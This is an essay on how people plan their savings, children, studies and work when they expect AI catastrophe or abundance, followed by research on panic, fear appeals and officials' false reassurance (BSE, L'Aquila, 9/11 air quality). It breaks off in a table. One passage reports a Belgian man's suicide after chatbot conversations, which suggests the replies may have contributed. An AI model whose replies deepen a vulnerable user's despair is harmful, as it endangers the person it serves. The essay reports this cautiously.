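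In this model, interest does not change the share if the woman lives only on her savings when she is old, because a higher return raises the value of every dollar she saves by the same proportion. The return matters more if abundance makes some savers very rich. *Eleven practical ways to prepare for AGI* gives the example of $1,000 growing to $1 million by 2040, when there may be new and much better things to buy, though capital might also be worth nothing by then. Gleave has put part of his money into companies that supply chips and data centres, with about half in broad world indexes. If AI disappoints, he expects to have many working years left to make up the loss.

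Finally, people can also spend their savings on donations. A couple who had given away half their income since 2014 drew on their savings to donate 81% in 2025, because giving seemed so urgent (*Donating 80% while it still counts*). They thought they could afford it. A reader with a much smaller pension said that reading about it made them slightly anxious.

Some people who expect AI to go well also see no reason to save. Fortune (2026) reported Elon Musk's advice not to worry about "squirreling money away for retirement in 10 or 20 years", because robots and AI would end scarcity. Musk and Soares have opposite expectations, but both imply a low n. Musk is a poor guide for others because he will never need a pension, while many workers have no other protection from hardship in old age, as Miami Herald's *Elon Musk has a shocking message on 401(k)s and Social Security* points out. Schrager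 (2026), in *Musk Is Wrong About AI and Retirement*, calls herself an AI optimist and invests her own money accordingly, but still tells people to save.

Most people can adjust their plans without abandoning them. One person who had come to expect powerful AI 20 years sooner than before compared the change to a terminal diagnosis (*How have shorter AI timelines been affecting you*). This person was still saving for retirement, but was spending more on quality of life and giving more parties.

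### Children

People can respond to the forecasts by saving a little less, but having a child is a yes-or-no decision. Krueger has chosen not to have children, according to Imera. Rodriguez told 80,000 Hours that some people who work on catastrophic risks delay having children or decide against it because the next few years may be the most important of their careers. They may be quite hopeful about a child's prospects but short of time.

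Mowshowitz thinks people should still have children, apart from a very few who are unusually well placed to reduce the danger. He would much rather exist for a while than never exist, and he thinks children give their parents hope and something to protect. He also doubts that not having children frees as much time as people think, because nobody can do creative work all day.

His comparison between a short life and no life is open to dispute. A child who is never conceived loses nothing, but a child who dies at ten loses a great deal, and her parents knew of the danger. One answer is that around 1800 roughly four in ten children died before age five, and few people now think all parents then did wrong by having children. But those parents had little control over whether they conceived, and the children who survived could expect the world to go on. The decision therefore depends on the size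 and timing of the risk. A couple who put the chance of catastrophe at 10% over several decades can expect their child to grow up, but a couple who put it at 90% within ten years would need to think that a short, happy childhood is worth having for its own sake.

Some parents have decided that it is. Ruby's wife wrote to their baby daughter that she couldn't promise her a good world, but hoped to give her a good childhood and "a house filled with love" (*A Slow Guide to Confronting Doom*). A father who lectures on global catastrophes remembered that his son, now happy and healthy, had faced worse odds as a newborn in intensive care.

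Liz Black, a writer who lives near Philadelphia, thought hard about climate change before she had a child. Her mother had written, while making the same choice, that life is worth repeating, and that sentence helped Black decide. She wasn't thinking about extinction by AI when her son was born three and a half years ago, but she now describes it as a constant quiet noise at the back of her mind, according to Vesti.bg's *Майките срещу AI*, a Bulgarian version of a CNN report. Black can no longer wait to see how AI turns out before deciding whether to become a parent, and most people who want children can wait only for a while. A woman of 25 can often put off the decision for five years and learn more about AI, but at 39 the same delay may leave her unable to have a child.

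Parents also have to decide what to tell their children. Mowshowitz wouldn't hide the danger from his children, just as he wouldn't hide the risk of nuclear war. But he thinks telling them they may not grow up would upset them to no purpose.

### Leaving university

Alice Blair enrolled at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology in 2023 and later left because she was afraid she "might not be alive to graduate". She now works as a technical writer at the Center for AI Safety and doesn't plan to return, according to Futurism's *AGI In the Sky*, which drew on a Forbes report from 2025. Nikola Jurković, a former member of Harvard's AI safety club, sympathised for a different reason. In his view, if AI will soon automate most careers, a year at university takes a year from a short working life.

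Jurković's argument depends heavily on when human-level AI arrives. One more year of study uses up a sixth of a six-year career, but only a fortieth of a 40-year one. Gary Marcus, a cognitive scientist who doubts that present methods will lead to human-level AI, objected that such an early arrival was very unlikely. Neither can be sure, and a student can decide what to do next September without settling their dispute.

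A student thinking of leaving university can compare finishing her degree with what she would do instead. Blair left for a job working on the problem that worried her, which is a much better reason than losing interest in lectures. A student with one year left gives up less by finishing than one who has just begun, and the degree will help her if life goes on as normal. Many universities allow a leave of absence, so she can try the work for a year and go back if it doesn't suit her or if the forecasts change.

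### The pace of work

People who work on AI risk often feel that they should work as hard as possible because time is short. But nobody knows when or whether an AI catastrophe will come, and someone who works at that pace for an unknown number of years will probably break down before those years are over. Working that hard makes sense when the deadline is known. A campaigner with three weeks left before a vote, for example, can work every evening and rest afterwards.

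Suppose a researcher working at a steady pace completes one unit of useful work a month. If she sprints, she completes 1.3 units a month for a year, then burns out and manages only 0.5. With these invented figures, the better pace depends on the deadline. After 12 months, the sprint has produced 15.6 units and the steady pace 12. The steady pace catches up after about 19 months, and after five years it has produced 60 units, compared with 39.6 for the sprint. If the deadline is equally likely to come after one year or after five, the steady pace produces 36 units on average and the sprint 27.6.

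The sprint looks better if the researcher would recover quickly, or if work done this year is worth much more than later work. The second may well be true for some people, such as those drafting the first laws on AI. They can still use the bill, rather than the end of the world, as their deadline.

Greenberg made a similar point about athletes, telling 80,000 Hours that nobody wins a race by running at top speed the whole way, and that someone who cared only about Olympic gold would still rest and vary her training. This matters because so many people in the field already report burnout. But his comparison applies to long races, since a sprinter would lose if she paced herself.

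In *A Slow Guide to Confronting Doom*, Ruby suggests that people work harder when they see a specific and promising way to help, and spend more time on hobbies when they don't. Ruby also divides activities into "harvesting" good things now and "sowing" for later, and thinks people need some of the harvest to stay productive. However, a tired researcher may decide her project is hopeless mainly because she is tired, so she should make that judgement after a holiday.

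Whether someone's work makes AI safer matters more than how fast they do it. Mowshowitz warned that people who go into AI to make it safer usually end up making it more powerful, which in his view makes things worse. He gave no figures, and people who work on safety at AI companies would dispute his claim. But if he is right about a particular job, doing it faster does more harm. Fortune (2026) reported that when Jacob Coxon left Anthropic in September 2026, he asked researchers at AI companies whether they should put their heads down because "it's happening anyway" or call for different conditions.

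Someone may know what to do next without knowing whether her side is winning. A reader of Mowshowitz's post on LessWrong recalled a chess lecture in which the speaker was explaining the best move in a difficult position when someone interrupted to ask whether Black was still losing. The speaker answered that a grandmaster thinks about "improving their position" rather than about winning or losing.

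### Why plans can lose their point

Some people's plans feel pointless even after they have decided to keep them. The philosopher Samuel Scheffler offered an explanation in *Death and the Afterlife* (2013). He used "afterlife" to mean the lives of other people after one's own death. He asked readers to imagine that they will live to a normal old age, but that an asteroid will destroy the Earth 30 days after they die. To set aside violent deaths, he also considered a world like that of P. D. James's novel *The Children of Men*, where nobody dies early but no more babies are born.

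Scheffler thought most people in either world would lose interest in much of what they do. A cancer researcher's work may take decades to help anyone. A historian or a composer hopes to add to a tradition that other people will continue. He suspected that even novels and good meals would give less pleasure. If he was right, people's projects depend more than they realise on strangers who don't yet exist. Knowing that they will die doesn't usually stop people from planting trees or writing books, but expecting humanity to end might.

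The same book includes replies by other philosophers. Harry Frankfurt answered that people value many things for their own sake, and that friendship and music would still be worth having even if there were no future generations. Susan Wolf pointed out that humanity will die out eventually. She argued that if this doesn't make today's work pointless, it isn't obvious why an earlier end should. She thought people might recover from their despair and find meaning in caring for one another.

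Wolf's reply works better for some projects than for others. A nurse who relieves a patient's pain today has done so whether humanity lasts 30 years or a million. But a researcher whose treatment will take 40 years to develop can finish it only if humanity lasts that long. Scheffler's argument is also partly a prediction about how people would feel, and nobody has been able to test it in the circumstances he described.

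Unlike his imaginary people, people who fear AI don't know that the end is coming. If p(doom) is 20%, there is still an 80% chance that the people the cancer researcher hopes to help will be alive. The threat weakens her reasons to continue by about a fifth, although on a bad day it may feel as if they have all gone. She can also do some work that helps people sooner, such as teaching a student or treating patients one day a week.

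Abundance could also take away her reasons for doing the research. If AI cures cancer in 2035, there will still be plenty of people, but they won't need her work.

### Expecting AI to go well

People who expect AI to go well have serious reasons, such as the prospect of curing diseases that kill millions every year. For a parent whose child has an incurable illness, faster medical research may matter more than any other effect of AI. One mother who feared for her son was surprised at how much it helped when a friend pointed out that AI might lengthen his life on average. If he had a 20% chance of dying at 10, a 70% chance of living to 80 and a 10% chance of living to 300, his average lifespan would be 88 years. That average may comfort her, but it includes a 20% chance that he dies at 10.

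Optimists can also be uneasy about the future they expect. The philosopher Nick Bostrom explored why in *Deep Utopia* (2024), which imagines a "solved world" where technology has met every practical need. Machines would do people's jobs, but they could also choose better presents, teach children better and keep people fit without exercise, so much of what people now do in their free time would no longer be useful either. The Miami Herald quoted Musk, who promotes this kind of future, asking whether people really want to get everything they want, "Because it means that your job won't matter".

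Bostrom thought such a life could still be very good. People could have great pleasure and rich experiences, enjoy activities for their own sake, and set goals that they have to reach by their own efforts, like a climber who refuses to take a helicopter to the top. They could also keep up traditions and honour promises that a machine couldn't fulfil for them, such as a father's promise to give a speech at his daughter's wedding.

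In a 2020 study of Swedish lottery players, Erik Lindqvist, Robert Östling and David Cesarini found that large wins raised satisfaction with life for more than a decade. This is some evidence against the idea that freedom from money worries soon becomes empty. But nobody has studied a society where almost no one's work is needed. The lottery winners could keep their jobs, and they lived among people who still needed one another's work.

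A person can also want the new world and grieve for the old one. A translator may think AI will do more good than harm and still mourn a craft that took her 20 years to learn. People can even grieve for a wonderful future they may never have. Ruby once expected to live for thousands of years with the help of advanced technology, and said so in a 2015 wedding speech. Now that catastrophe seems more likely, Ruby mourns those years as well as the years of an ordinary life.

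Hope for abundance can lead people to neglect their present lives. A man may leave his high blood pressure untreated because he thinks AI will soon cure heart disease, or stay in a job he hates because he thinks nobody will have to work by 2035. Like the colostomy patients who were waiting for a second operation, he has little reason to get used to a life he expects to leave. But if he believes his forecast, he should look after his heart more carefully, because he has more to lose by dying before it comes true. He can also ask how he would feel about his choice if abundance came 20 years late.

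Enjoyable daydreams may make such delays more likely. In experiments published in 2011, Heather Barry Kappes and Gabriele Oettingen asked some participants to picture a desired future in an idealised way. Women who imagined looking and feeling good in fashionable high heels had lower systolic blood pressure afterwards than women who imagined the shoes more critically. The researchers took this as a sign of lower energy. In another experiment, students who pictured the coming week going wonderfully felt less energetic than students who let their thoughts wander, and later reported getting less done.

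The samples were small, and a week at university is very different from the future of AI. Lower blood pressure can also mean that someone is relaxed, which a frightened person might welcome at bedtime. The results still qualify Bovens's view that picturing a good outcome strengthens people's resolve. It may strengthen their resolve when they picture the steps that lead to the outcome, but weaken it when they enjoy the outcome as if it had already happened.

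This doesn't mean that optimists should lower their estimates. In 1991 Oettingen and Thomas Wadden followed 25 women in a weight-loss programme. Those who expected to succeed lost more weight than those who didn't, but those with the most positive fantasies about being slim lost less. Such a small study can't show that either the expectations or the fantasies caused these differences.

Oettingen later developed a method called mental contrasting, in which people picture what they want and then the main obstacle in their way. In her studies, people who used it tended to try harder when they had good reason to expect success and less hard when they didn't. A woman who looks forward to the free time AI may bring could picture herself playing the cello, then ask what is stopping her from booking a lesson this month.

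## Does frightening news make people panic, freeze or act?

Many people who take AI risk seriously still save, study and raise children. Officials often doubt that the wider public would cope so well with bad news. They worry that it will cause panic or make people feel too helpless to act, and some conclude that saying less is safer. Researchers have tested both predictions, though mostly with fires, missiles and diseases rather than AI.

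### What counts as panic

Panic can mean either a feeling or a way of behaving. Quarantelli (2001), in *The Sociology of Panic*, traced the older meaning, extreme and groundless fear, to the Greek god Pan, who was said to cause it. Other writers use the word for headlong flight in which people abandon ordinary social rules, as when parents leave young children behind to save themselves. A woman who cries after reading that AI may kill her family isn't panicking in the second sense, nor in the first if she has good grounds for her fear.

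People flee in panic only if they have some hope of escape. Quarantelli noted that people trapped in a sunken submarine or a collapsed mine don't panic, because they see no way out. *Common Misconceptions about Disasters* lists several conditions that usually have to occur together for people to panic: they feel they are about to be trapped in a confined space, the exits seem to be closing fast, running looks like the only way to survive, and nobody is there to help. A forecast about AI meets almost none of these conditions, since the danger may be years away and there is no exit to rush towards. People may well feel hopeless about it, which is a reason to worry about paralysis rather than panic.

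### How often people panic

The sociologist Lee Clarke reviewed about 50 years of disaster research and concluded that people rarely flee recklessly or selfishly. In *Panic*, Clarke (2002) described the 1977 fire at the Beverly Hills Supper Club in Kentucky, which killed 165 people. About 1,200 people were in the club's Cabaret Room when staff told them to leave, and most lined up calmly at two side exits. Once smoke and flames came in, some screamed, pushed or jumped over tables, but they didn't attack the people in front of them. Clarke thought more would have survived if they had felt urgency sooner.

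Survivors often use the word "panic" for fear alone. When an airliner crashed and caught fire in Little Rock in 1999, one passenger said panic had set in. But he then described trying with several other men to pull an exit wider, and letting a flight attendant and six to eight other people out before him. Quarantelli, who co-founded the Disaster Research Center, told Clarke he could name only a very few marginal cases of panic from nearly 700 field studies. Mawson (2005) also found that mass panic is uncommon and that people in danger more often help one another.

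This is good evidence against the way films portray disasters, but it doesn't reliably show how often people panic. Clarke admitted that nobody had surveyed disasters well enough to produce statistics. Researchers also depend heavily on the accounts of survivors, who may prefer to remember the moments when they helped. And the definition of panic leaves out some damaging behaviour. If thousands of people hear that their bank is in trouble and withdraw their savings, they can ruin it without pushing anyone, and each of them may be acting sensibly. So research on fires can't rule out a rush to sell shares after an alarming announcement about AI.

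News reports of panic need checking too. In 1938 an American radio drama presented a Martian invasion as news, and newspapers reported that terrified listeners had fled. According to Quarantelli, only about 12% of the audience thought it might be real, and the stories of flight came from sensational press reports rather than the survey of listeners. A Swedish station later broadcast a fictional report about an accident at a nuclear plant, and within an hour other media were describing widespread panic. Researchers then found that fewer than 10% of the audience had thought the report might be real, fewer than 1% had done anything in response and nobody had fled.

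Most listeners to both programmes didn't think they were in danger, so the broadcasts are better evidence of how journalists behave than of how frightened people do. The 2018 nerve agent poisoning of a former Russian spy in Salisbury, England, is a better test because the danger was real. In *Public responses to the Salisbury Novichok incident*, about 41% of 500 local people reported at least moderate anxiety, but only 7% had high anxiety. About 19% had deliberately gone into the city less often, which was a rational response.

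### Who believes in panic

In *Elites and Panic*, Clarke and Chess (2008) argue that people in power may fear public panic, cause it or panic themselves, though they call their argument "evocative, not definitive". In *Psychological disaster myths in the perception and management of mass emergencies*, Drury, Novelli and Stott measured the fear of public panic directly. Their British survey had 448 respondents, including police officers, civilian safety professionals (such as emergency planners), football stewards, students and other members of the public. Respondents rated statements about emergencies from 1 (strong disagreement) to 7 (strong agreement).

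| Statement | Police | Civilian safety professionals | General public |
|---|---|---|---|
| Crowds panic | 4.07 | 3.86 | 5.30 |
| Emotion and instinct overcome reason | 4.58 | 4.52 | 5.28 |
| Survivors help one another | 4.79 | 5.04 | 4.91 |
| Officials should restrict information | 2.76 | 3.00 | 3.47 |

The police seem to have overestimated how irrational the public is, though less than the public itself did. The police were neutral about whether crowds panic, and the public believed more strongly that crowds do. But the police agreed that instinct overcomes reason in a crowd and that the emergency services are immune to panic.

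Every group, on average, opposed restricting information, but people who believed more strongly in mass panic were more willing to restrict it. This belief accounted for 19% of the variation in answers. The sample wasn't representative, and favouring openness on a questionnaire is easier than releasing bad news during an emergency.

Saying too little can make people anxious as well. *Effective Responder Communication Improves Efficiency and Psychological Outcomes* describes an exercise in which volunteers went through decontamination after a simulated chemical incident. Over a third of those who got the usual amount of communication said they felt anxious because responders told them too little. Nobody said this in a group whose responders explained much more. Anxiety was low overall, probably because the volunteers knew they were safe.

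### The missile alert in Hawaii

At 8:07 a.m. on 13 January 2018, people across Hawaii received an emergency alert about an incoming ballistic missile. It told them to seek shelter immediately and added, "THIS IS NOT A DRILL." An employee of the state's emergency agency had sent it by mistake during an exercise. Officials announced the error on social media 13 minutes later but took 38 minutes to send a correction to people's phones. Many people found the alert believable because North Korea had been testing missiles and threatening the United States.

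*The Hawaii nuclear alert* (Gissing and Avci, 2018) analysed media interviews with 207 people who had received the warning. Of these, 136 had taken some protective action, such as sheltering, warning others, packing supplies or gathering their families. When people described their feelings, 51 said they had been fearful, 21 panicked and 13 calm. Eighteen hadn't known what to do, and sixteen had done nothing, including seven who thought nothing could help. These counts are rough, because journalists chose whom to interview and what to publish, and the analysis was not peer reviewed.

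A separate survey by DeYoung, Sutton and colleagues found more hesitation. Most respondents looked for more information before they sought shelter, according to the University of Georgia's *Don't panic*. They checked the news and social media and watched what other people were doing, which disaster researchers call "milling". *Death was not in the agenda for the day* (2019), the researchers' paper on the survey, also describes some fatalism during the alert and lingering symptoms of traumatic stress afterwards. The respondents were volunteers, so people upset by the alert may have been keener to take part.

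Milling, or seeking confirmation before acting on a warning, could get people killed when a missile is minutes away. People who read an alarming claim about AI usually have time to check it, so the same habit would help them.

Murthy, Krishna and colleagues (2019), in *Public Health Emergency Risk Communication and Social Media Reactions*, read 14,530 tweets from the 38 minutes of the alert and the 38 minutes after the correction. During the alert, people tried to understand the warning, confirm it and pass it on, and many expressed fear. After the correction, they also blamed the authorities, wondered how they could trust the next alert and complained that they hadn't known how to shelter from a missile.

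University of California, Irvine's *Tweets show lingering fear after Hawaii's false missile alert* describes a study of 1.2 million tweets by 14,830 people. During the alert, the anxiety they expressed rose by 3.4% every 15 minutes, which compounds to about 9% over 38 minutes. Some people's anxiety stayed high for at least two days. Tweets are an imperfect measure of feeling, but the result fits the survey's reports of lingering stress. Frightening news can harm people even when they behave sensibly and don't panic.

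### When fear leads to action

The worry about paralysis has more support than the worry about panic. In 1992 the communication researcher Kim Witte proposed the extended parallel process model to explain why frightening messages sometimes lead people to protect themselves and sometimes don't. According to the model, a person first judges how bad a threat is and how likely it is to affect her. If it seems minor or unlikely, she stops thinking about it. If it frightens her, she considers whether the recommended response would work and whether she could carry it out.

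If she believes both, she tries to control the danger. If she doubts either, she tries to control her fear instead, perhaps by avoiding the subject, denying the threat or deciding that the speaker is manipulating her. Suppose two articles report that a scientist puts the risk of an AI catastrophe at 10%. The first stops there, while the second adds that a committee will vote on a safety bill on Thursday and explains how to contact its members. The model predicts that the second article will lead more readers to act, provided they think the bill would help and the committee listens to callers.

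*Appealing to Fear* (Tannenbaum, Hepler and colleagues, 2015) was the largest review of frightening messages up to that time, combining 248 samples with 27,372 people. The experiments dated from 1962 to 2014, according to the University of Illinois' *There is something to fear* (2015). Compared with control conditions, frightening messages had an average effect of 0.29 standard deviations on a combined measure of attitudes, intentions and behaviour. This means the average person who saw a frightening message was more persuaded than about 61% of the comparison group.

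Frightening messages worked better when they also told people that they could act or that acting would help. Those without such statements had weaker effects but didn't generally backfire, which is evidence against the strongest version of the claim that fear alone paralyses people. Very frightening messages worked no worse than moderately frightening ones. Messages that recommended doing something once, such as getting vaccinated, worked better than those that recommended something people must keep doing, such as exercising.

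Tannenbaum and colleagues concluded that there were "no identified circumstances" in which fear appeals backfired. They counted a message as effective if it persuaded people more than the comparison did, so a man who booked a cancer test and then lay awake for a month would count as a success. Only 71 of the 248 studies measured fear, and an average can hide people who reacted badly. A 2013 meta-analysis by Gjalt-Jorn Peters and colleagues, which used stricter criteria, found that threatening messages changed behaviour only when people felt able to respond.

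The recommendations in this research also typically protected the person who followed them. A woman who gets vaccinated, for example, lowers her own risk of disease whatever her neighbours do. Her safety from an AI catastrophe depends on companies and governments, so a message about AI has to persuade her that acting with others could work.

### Messages about climate change and AI

Climate change also requires people to act together. In a 2024 study, Madalina Vlasceanu and colleagues tested 11 short interventions on 59,440 people in 63 countries. One aroused negative emotions by describing the destruction climate change causes. The researchers measured belief in climate change, support for climate policies and willingness to share information about it online. They also offered participants a tedious task, searching pages of numbers for those that fitted a rule, and had a tree planted for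 each page completed.

The gloomy message increased sharing by about 12%, more than any other intervention, but people who received it completed less of the tree-planting task than the control group did. None of the 11 interventions increased effort on the task, and several lowered it.

This result doesn't prove that fear paralyses people. Some of the less frightening interventions also reduced tree planting, and participants may simply have been tired after reading or writing about the climate. Searching for numbers is also different from joining a campaign, which people do with others and over a longer period. But because sharing is easy to count, it can make an alarming campaign look more successful than it is. Someone who forwards many articles about AI may feel that she has acted, even if she has mainly made her friends afraid too.

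Emma Hoes and Fabrizio Gilardi tested the common objection that talk of human extinction distracts people from harms AI already causes, such as discrimination and misinformation. In three experiments with 10,800 people in the United States and Britain, published in *Proceedings of the National Academy of Sciences* in 2025, they showed participants news headlines about AI's catastrophic risks, immediate harms or benefits. The headlines about catastrophe increased concern about catastrophe but didn't reduce concern about immediate harms, which worried people more throughout.

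Hoes and Gilardi's result is good evidence that individual readers can worry about one danger without worrying less about others. It is weaker evidence about newspapers and parliaments, which have limited space and time. A committee that holds six hearings on extinction may have no time left for discrimination, even if every member is concerned about both. The experiments also measured concern shortly after people saw a few headlines, not whether they slept badly or did anything a month later. To test for paralysis, researchers could give some people an article about the risk alone and others the same article with a realistic way to help, then compare the groups' sleep, avoidance and political activity a month later.

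### People who can't do much

Witte's model predicts that people will cope badly when they are frightened and have no effective response. A campaigner may therefore be tempted to exaggerate what people can do, for example by telling a nurse with two jobs that signing a petition will save humanity. This is another kind of false reassurance. If she signs and the danger remains, she may conclude that the campaigner also lied about the danger.

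He could truthfully tell her that one signature matters little but that large numbers of voters can sometimes change a law. He could also ask her to do one thing, such as writing to her representative before a vote, since frightening messages work best when they recommend a one-time action. After that, reading ten more alarming articles would probably frighten her more without giving her anything new to do.

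The model is meant to explain why people ignore warnings, so in it, managing fear counts mainly as a failure. But the nurse can manage her fear without denying the danger, and once she has checked whether she can help, managing it may be the most sensible thing left for her to do.

A person's lack of influence is a weak reason for officials to keep frightening news from her, although avoiding the subject seemed to help patients the night before surgery. Almost every voter has little influence alone, and if officials soothed all of them, hardly anyone would be left to demand better laws. Officials are also poor judges of who is powerless when public pressure would fall on them.

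### Documented harms of alarm

Some people have died or been accused of violence after becoming afraid of a catastrophe. In September 2008 a 16-year-old girl in India died by suicide around the time physicists switched on the Large Hadron Collider, a machine for studying particles. Her father said she had been frightened by television programmes claiming it might destroy the world. His account makes it plausible that the coverage contributed, but suicide usually has several causes, and nobody can tell from a news report what else was troubling her. Physicists had examined the claim that the machine was dangerous and found no basis for it.

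A Belgian man with severe anxiety about climate change died by suicide in 2023 after six weeks of conversations with a chatbot. His widow told the newspaper *La Libre* that he would still be alive without those conversations. He was not afraid of AI, and had come to hope it would save the planet. His fear about the climate, his isolation and the chatbot's replies may all have contributed, but the published accounts aren't enough to tell which did.

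In April 2026 police arrested a 20-year-old man on suspicion of attacking the San Francisco home of Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive. Prosecutors said he was carrying writings about the danger of extinction from AI, and his lawyer said he was in a mental-health crisis. Both accounts could be true. The writings would be evidence of what he feared but wouldn't explain why he allegedly turned to violence when nearly everyone with the same fear does not.

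The link to fear of AI is less clear in the case of the Zizians, a small American group that investigators have connected with six deaths between 2022 and 2025. Prosecutors have charged several members with serious crimes. Some members came from circles that worried about AI, but the group also held radical views about animals and unusual theories about the mind, and one of the dead was a landlord who had a rent dispute with members. Fear of AI may have drawn some of them together without motivating any killing.

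A few cases can't show how often alarm causes such harm. In the Quinnipiac poll from September 2026, 38% of American adults were very concerned that AI could threaten human survival. About 49,000 people die by suicide in the United States each year, so if very concerned people died at the same rate as everyone else, they would account for more than 18,000 of those deaths. A reporter could therefore find tragic cases among them even if fear of AI caused none of the deaths. But if that fear raised their suicide rate by only 1%, it would cause more than 180 extra deaths a year, and nobody would notice the increase from individual stories.

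## What happened when officials gave false reassurance?

Officials are sometimes tempted to calm the public with more certainty than they have, because alarm can hurt people. False reassurance means telling people they are safer than the speaker believes or has evidence for, so even a minister who sincerely thinks there is no danger can give it. Inquiries and courts have examined three cases in detail, involving British beef, an Italian earthquake and the air in New York after the attacks of 11 September 2001. In the American swine flu campaign of 1976, officials made the opposite mistake.

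### British beef

In 1986 vets identified a new and always fatal brain disease in British cattle, bovine spongiform encephalopathy (BSE). It had probably spread through feed that contained the remains of other cattle. Scrapie, a similar disease of sheep, had existed for over two centuries without any sign that people could catch it, and many scientists expected BSE to behave the same way.

The government asked a working party under the zoologist Richard Southwood to assess the danger. In February 1989 it reported that BSE was most unlikely to affect human health, but added that the consequences would be extremely serious if this judgement was wrong. Later that year the government banned cattle brains, spinal cords and some other organs from human food.

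The public heard much more about the opinion than about the warning. In May 1990 a cat died of a disease similar to BSE, which suggested that BSE might infect species that scrapie had not. The agriculture minister, John Gummer, responded by offering his four-year-old daughter a burger in front of the cameras. This couldn't show that beef was safe, since any illness would take years to appear. The chief medical officer also said that everyone, including children, could eat beef safely.

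The BSE Inquiry, led by the judge Lord Phillips, found in its *Findings and Conclusions* (2000) that some official statements didn't explain that beef was safe only if people followed the precautions, and gave the impression that people couldn't catch BSE at all. Officials also failed to tell the people who had to carry out and enforce the precautions about the possible risk. A slaughterhouse worker who thinks BSE is harmless to people has little reason to remove every piece of spinal cord.

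Ministers wanted to prevent panic among shoppers and protect beef exports, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Britain Minimized 'Mad Cow' Illness, Report Says*. But the BSE Inquiry concluded that the government believed the risk was remote and so hadn't lied. The inquiry, quoted in The Independent, said officials felt "in their heart of hearts" that it would never happen, though many could see that the risk existed.

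In *'Too secret...too late'*, Southwood blamed the agriculture ministry for reading scientific advice too optimistically. Farmers Weekly's *Government adviser saw BSE risk to humans in 1989* (1998) reported that he had written of a "moderately high" risk in a private letter in July 1989 about injections made with cattle serum. The letter doesn't show that he secretly thought beef was dangerous.

On 20 March 1996 the government announced that ten young people had developed a new form of Creutzfeldt-Jakob disease, a fatal brain disorder, and that BSE was the most likely cause. The European Union banned British beef exports within a week. The agriculture minister told Parliament that the disease had killed 86 people by February 2001 (Hansard, 2001). The British total eventually reached 178. The government destroyed 4.4 million cattle as a precaution, and the crisis cost taxpayers more than £5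 billion, according to The Telegraph.

The inquiry called the campaign of reassurance a mistake and said that the public felt betrayed in 1996. The number of deaths the campaign caused is less clear. Many victims probably caught the disease before the 1989 ban, when even an honest minister would have known little. Southwood thought nobody might ever be certain that lax enforcement after 1989 had caused any deaths. The clearest harm was to trust, although people who gave up beef in 1990 would have lowered their own risk.

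An accurate statement in 1990 might have been: "We think it unlikely that people can catch BSE, but we don't know, and we may not find out for years. We have banned the parts of the animal most likely to carry it. How safe beef is depends on how well slaughterhouses remove those parts." People could then have decided for themselves whether to keep eating beef.

### The tremors at L'Aquila

Earthquakes had badly damaged L'Aquila, a medieval city in central Italy, several times. *The L'Aquila sentences* (Bettini, 2015) recounts that a new series of tremors began in the area in January 2009. A local laboratory technician frightened residents by claiming he could predict earthquakes from radon gas, a method seismologists don't consider reliable.

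On 31 March experts from the government's Major Risks Commission met in the city. In a recorded phone call, Guido Bertolaso, the head of the Civil Protection Agency, had described the meeting as a "media operation" to calm people. According to the minutes, the experts gave cautious opinions. Enzo Boschi, a leading seismologist, thought a major earthquake like the one in 1703 was unlikely in the short term but said he couldn't rule it out.

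Bertolaso's deputy, Bernardo De Bernardinis, was far less cautious in a television interview recorded before the meeting. He said scientists had told him there was no danger, because the tremors were releasing energy, and that the situation was favourable. He also agreed with the interviewer that people could relax over a glass of wine.

The claim about energy was wrong. Each whole step in magnitude represents about 32 times as much energy, so a tremor of magnitude 4.1, like the one that shook the city on 30 March, releases about 1/2,000 as much as an earthquake of magnitude 6.3. Even dozens of such tremors would have done almost nothing to prevent a large earthquake. A cluster of tremors makes a large earthquake somewhat more likely over the next few days, though the chance usually remains low.

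On 6 April at 3:32 a.m., an earthquake of magnitude 6.3 killed 309 people and displaced 65,000, according to ANSA's *Earthquake scientists acquitted in L'Aquila ruling* (2014). Prosecutors charged De Bernardinis and six scientists with involuntary manslaughter, accusing them of assessing the risk carelessly and wrongly reassuring residents. Many newspapers misreported the charge as failing to predict an earthquake.

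In October 2012 a judge convicted all seven and sentenced each to six years in prison. In his 943-page explanation, he criticised their "conscious and uncritical" part in Bertolaso's media operation, according to Physics World. He also found their assessment superficial, according to Skeptical Inquirer's *Italian Court Acquits Six Convicted Seismologists* (2016).

An appeal court acquitted all six scientists in November 2014, and Italy's highest court confirmed their acquittal a year later. *Verdict of the Supreme Court*, a statement from the Italian geophysics institute INGV, lists them as Franco Barberi, Enzo Boschi, Michele Calvi, Mauro Dolce, Claudio Eva and Giulio Selvaggi. The appeal judges cut De Bernardinis's sentence to two years, and the highest court upheld his conviction, according to Physics Today's *Italian scientists acquitted in L'Aquila earthquake case* (2015).

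The acquittal cleared the scientists of criminal liability but left open whether they should have corrected the official's mistake about earthquakes. At the appeal, the prosecutor pointed out that Barberi had asked the other experts about the energy idea during the meeting and none of them had replied (MirTesen's *Appeals court overturns manslaughter convictions of six*). Defence lawyers argued that informing the public was the job of the civil protection officials. They may have been right, but a seismologist who hears an official repeat a mistake about earthquakes is well placed to correct it.

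Prosecutors argued that the reassurance had led to deaths by persuading residents to stay indoors. Many local families traditionally left their homes after a tremor and spent the night in a car or a square. Two tremors struck in the hours before the earthquake, and some survivors testified that they would have gone outside if officials hadn't told them there was no danger. Vincenzo Vittorini, a surgeon, remembered that his father always took the family out. His own family stayed in that night, partly because of the official message, he said, and his wife and daughter died.

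His account is believable, but grieving people may look back and give one remark too much weight. It was a cold night, and after three months of tremors some families would probably have stayed in bed whatever they had heard on television. The case concerned only 29 of the dead, and the appeal court didn't accept that De Bernardinis's words had caused all of those deaths. It cleared him over 16 but not the other 13, according to Scientific American's *Seismologists Cleared of Manslaughter for Downplaying Quake Risk*. Nobody compared families who had seen the interview with similar families who hadn't.

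De Bernardinis could have said what experts at the meeting already knew: "Nobody can predict earthquakes. A large one is unlikely this week, but a little more likely than it was before the tremors began. Many old buildings here would not withstand it. If you usually go outside after a tremor, we are not advising you to stop."

### The air in Lower Manhattan

When the World Trade Center collapsed, dust containing asbestos, lead, glass fibres and concrete covered Lower Manhattan, and the ruins burned for months. The Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) began collecting samples the same day. On 18 September 2001, the EPA's head, Christine Todd Whitman, said she was glad to reassure people in New York and Washington that their air was safe to breathe.

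The EPA's internal watchdog, the Office of Inspector General, concluded in *EPA's Response to the World Trade Center Collapse* (2003) that the agency didn't have enough data on 18 September to support Whitman's claim. The EPA's sampling dates show that it had no results at all for several pollutants by then.

| Pollutant in outdoor air | Sampling began | First results |
|---|---|---|
| Asbestos | 12 September | 13 September |
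| Benzene | 16 September | 17 September |
| Dioxin | 16 September | 28 September |
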